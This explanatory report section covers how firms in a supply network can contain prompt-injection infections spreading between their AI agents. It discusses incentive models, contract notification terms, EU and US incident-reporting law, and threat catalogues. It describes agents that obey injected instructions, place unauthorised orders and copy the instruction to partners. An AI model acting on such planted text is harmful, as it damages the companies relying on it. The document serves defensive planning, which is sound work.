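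## Agreeing on notification and disconnection between companies

A company can isolate its own agents and refuse a partner's messages, but it can't clean the partner's agents. In the example network, where R is 1.33 without a quarantine, a buyer that makes its own agent completely immune lowers R only to 1.25, so an outbreak can still grow among the other members. To contain it, companies have to warn one another and cut links quickly, which is much easier if they have agreed on the terms beforehand.

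### Spread that no single company can see

Reid and colleagues explain that under the federated governance typical of supply networks, a company can't inspect a partner's agents or control how an infection reaches its own. Each company also keeps its own logs and identifies agents in its own way, so nobody can join two companies' records unless both companies have prepared for it. The furniture maker and the carrier in the hinge example might never find out that they had the same problem.

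Mistakes are also harder to reverse between companies than within one. If the distributor's infected agent orders 5,000 extra hinges, the factory may ship them within hours. To undo the order, the distributor has to rely on the factory's goodwill, the contract or a court, all of which take far longer than the agents did.

### Why both companies may leave themselves unprotected

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analysed whether companies spend enough on protection when their safety also depends on others. Its main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in itself but not those transferred from another airline. A company that screens messages from strangers but trusts those from its partners is in a similar position.

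Suppose an unprotected company has a 20% chance of catching an infection from a stranger, which would cost it 1,000, and a 10% chance of passing an infection to its partner, which would also lose 1,000. Protection costs 185 and stops every infection from strangers but none from the partner. A second infection does no extra damage. These figures, from Kunreuther and Heal, give the following expected costs.

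| | Distributor protected | Distributor unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker protected | 185 each | Furniture maker 285, distributor 200 |
| Furniture maker unprotected | Furniture maker 200, distributor 285 | 280 each |

If the distributor is protected, protection saves the furniture maker 200, which is more than it costs. If the distributor is unprotected, it might still infect the furniture maker, so protection saves only 180, which is less than it costs. Each company therefore pays for protection only if it expects the other to do the same. Both may remain unprotected as a result, which costs each of them 95 more than if both were protected.

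The problem gets worse with more partners. Let *p* be the chance of an infection from a stranger, *q* the chance of one from each unprotected contact, *L* the loss and *m* the number of unprotected contacts. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, protection is worth

pL(1 − q)ᵐ

With the same figures, if no other company is protected, protection is worth 146 to a supplier in the example network, 22 to a buyer and only 2 to the freight platform. The best-connected members therefore have the least reason to pay for protection, although protecting them would help the others most. In practice, a hub probably has more to lose than a small supplier, which would partly offset this.

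The argument applies less to fixed fields and resistant models, which also stop infections from partners. They work more like vaccination, which Kunreuther and Heal treat separately. A vaccine is worth most to someone whose neighbours are unvaccinated, so some people get vaccinated and others rely on them. Companies are most likely to neglect barriers on outgoing messages, which mainly protect their partners, so a contract can help most by requiring those barriers.

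### Penalties, insurers and large buyers

In the two-company example, protection costs 185 but is worth only 180 to a company whose partner is unprotected. A penalty or discount of just over 5 therefore makes protection worthwhile whatever the partner does.

Liability has a stronger effect. If a company had to pay for the infections it passed on, protection could be worth up to 300 to it. But someone would have to prove where an infection came from. Kunreuther and Heal cite the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, where experts took many months to work out which bag had carried the bomb and where it came from. Tracing an injected instruction through five companies could be just as difficult, so a liability clause is of little use unless the companies also agree to keep and share records.

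Ordinary insurance helps less, because an insurer usually pays for its own client's losses regardless of who caused them. If the client's partner is unprotected, the insurer saves only 180 when the client protects itself, so it won't offer a bigger discount than that. A single insurer that covered both companies could require both to protect themselves and give each a discount of 200. Insurance can also make companies less careful if the insurer can't check what they do.

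If a few large members protect themselves, everyone else may follow. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping when the parties differ. In the example network, if the four buyers and the platform all protect themselves, protection is worth 200 to each of the 40 suppliers, so they all have a reason to pay for it. If the platform stays unprotected, protection is worth only 180 to each supplier, and none of them will pay for it.

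A large buyer can also refuse to let its agent exchange free text with unprotected suppliers. This works only if the supplier depends on the buyer more than the reverse. A small furniture maker can't dictate terms to the only factory that makes its hinges. The buyer should also ask for the results of a test with a harmless marker, because a supplier can easily promise to be careful and not follow through.

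### Six terms to settle in advance

1. What counts as a reportable infection. A practical test is whether a message to the partner contained an injected instruction, even if the sender's agent merely forwarded it. An unconfirmed alarm shouldn't count, because nearly all alarms are false.
2. How soon to give notice. An hour from confirmation is reasonable where agents answer one another within minutes. The notice should go by phone to a named person, since an agent may be reading the usual mailbox.
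3. Who may cut a link without liability. Either company could have the right to block free text at once on reasonable suspicion, without paying for the resulting delays, if it phones the partner and keeps orders moving. After a day, it should have to show evidence or restore the link. The terms for a platform should name the people who can order a full disconnection and state who bears the cost.
4. What evidence to share. The partner needs a list of the suspect messages it received, with times, and a way to search for copies. It doesn't need other customers' names or prices.
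5. How orders continue. The companies can agree on forms and phone numbers in advance, and on who can approve an order. They also need a rule for orders that an infected agent has already placed, such as a right to cancel until the goods leave the warehouse.
6. How to approve reconnection. Each company could show the other its test results, and neither should have to accept free text again until it is satisfied.

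For the fourth term, Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account and reveals later changes, though it doesn't prove that an action took place. The companies also need a common way to identify agents and a log that none of them can alter unnoticed. Vendors may adopt incompatible standards for this, and no institution is yet clearly responsible for linking their identity systems.

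A warning that includes the injected instruction could infect an agent at the partner company that reads it. It is safer to send digital fingerprints of short passages from the instruction, which a program can compare with stored messages but an agent can't follow. Fingerprints don't match reworded versions, so a named employee may still need the original text, sent in an encrypted file that no agent can open.

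An agreement between two companies also has to cover warnings to other companies. The furniture maker and the carrier have no contract with each other, so the distributor should have to warn everyone its agent has written to since the infection began. Warnings passed on this way can be too slow. Suppose an instruction reaches one more company every hour and has an eight-hour head start. The warning catches up at the sixteenth company if each company takes half an hour to warn the next, but never catches up if each takes an hour.

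A platform can warn all its members at once and put the same terms in every member's contract. Without those shared terms, the buyers and suppliers in the example network would need 80 separate agreements, for which a trade association could draft a standard text. The platform or the association could also organise joint tests, which Reid and colleagues consider essential because testing agents one at a time can't reliably show how an infection would spread between them.

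### What the law already requires

Existing laws deal mainly with reports to authorities. The European Union's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport and some manufacturing, but not furniture. A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

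The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services (Springlex, 2024). A hidden line that an agent copies into an order record arguably compromises the record's integrity. However, an incident is significant only if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company or considerable damage to others. An infected agent that can cancel orders or change payment details might meet this test before it has done any harm, while a line that only makes emails longer would not. The directive doesn't mention injected instructions, so a company has to judge this itself.

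NIS2 also requires companies, where appropriate, to tell the recipients of their services about significant incidents likely to affect those services. Those recipients are customers, so an infected buyer has no such duty to warn its suppliers. However, covered companies must manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers, which gives them a good reason to put notification terms in their contracts.

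The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets separate rules for financial companies such as banks and insurers. It matters to a supply network when, for example, a bank's agent handles invoices that the bank finances. Springlex's *Article 19 Reporting of major ICT-related incidents* defines a major incident as one with a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the company has to inform them without undue delay. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, DORA also requires plans for informing other financial companies that act as counterparts. The Dutch financial regulator AFM expects firms to record every incident, including infections too small to count as major.

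The United States has no equivalent general duty in force. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will extend the duty to critical infrastructure companies, but its final rule has been under White House review since 1 October. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) notes that the final rule could materially change who has to report and what they have to report. Separate state laws may apply if an infected agent leaks personal data.

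| Rule | Who has to report | First deadline | Would an infected agent trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Companies in listed sectors | 24 hours | Probably, if it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage |
| DORA | Financial companies | In line with NIS2 | Only if it seriously affects critical or important functions |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies, once the rule takes effect | 72 hours | Depends on the final rule |

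Even the shortest of these deadlines is too long for a fast outbreak. If an instruction moves to a new company every hour, it can pass through 24 companies before the first early warning is due. In the example network, where an infected platform spreads the instruction to about one company a day, a report within 24 hours could still be useful.

The EU may soon change where companies send their reports. In October 2026 its member states backed an entry point in each country instead of one for the whole EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

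### Describing an infection and passing on the warning

Companies can combine reports more easily if they use the same terms. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS has entries for direct and indirect prompt injection and for self-replicating prompts, which are injected instructions that make a model repeat them in its output. Citing the self-replication entry in a report is enough to warn readers that the instruction may have spread to others.

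CISA's new reporting form, released in November, uses MITRE's older catalogue of general cyberattacks, ATT&CK. Companies use the form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and an injected instruction doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A company should therefore state that the instruction copies itself and list the partners its agent wrote to. Otherwise, CISA could treat several reports of the same cascade as unrelated incidents.

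Under NIS2, companies report incidents to a national incident-response team or another authority. The team should reply within 24 hours where possible, and the authorities inform other affected EU countries where appropriate. This gives the authorities a chance to connect incidents that the companies involved see as unrelated.

Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre, a member organisation that circulates warnings among companies, often with labels that show how widely each warning may be shared. These centres suit supply networks less well, because a furniture maker, a distributor and a carrier may belong to different centres or to none. The centres would have to pass warnings to one another, and small suppliers would still depend on their customers or a platform to hear about an outbreak.

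Legal protection for sharing such warnings is uncertain in the United States. A 2015 law protects companies that share threat data from liability, but only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have asked for a renewal (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

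### Warning partners early or keeping quiet

A supplier that discloses an infection may lose customers. After NotPetya, affected customers were more likely to drop the suppliers that the attack had hit. But those customers had suffered from missed deliveries, so this doesn't show how they would have reacted to an early warning about an infection that had done little harm.

Whether a supplier warns its customers about an infection depends largely on how likely they are to find out anyway. Suppose that 5% of customers leave after an early warning, 20% leave if they discover the infection themselves, and none leave if it stays secret. The supplier then loses fewer customers on average by warning them if the chance of discovery is above 25%. Signed records raise that chance, so the agreement on evidence also gives companies a reason to speak up. A supplier that keeps quiet also leaves its customers'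 agents infected, and those agents may send the instruction back after the supplier has cleaned its own.

Contracts can make it less risky for a company to tell a partner about an infection. They can provide that a notice isn't an admission of fault, that the partner must keep it confidential, and that prompt notice alone isn't grounds for ending the contract. NIS2 has a similar rule, under which notifying alone doesn't increase a company's liability, although the company can still be liable for the infection itself. Even with these protections, a customer could order less the next year without giving a reason.

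If a supplier warned its customers about every alarm, they would soon stop listening. While it checks a suspicion, it can hold back its agent's free-text messages and send orders through forms, which protects its customers without accusing anyone or starting a rumour. Once it confirms that an injected instruction went out, it should warn the recipients immediately, even if it doesn't yet know where the instruction came from.
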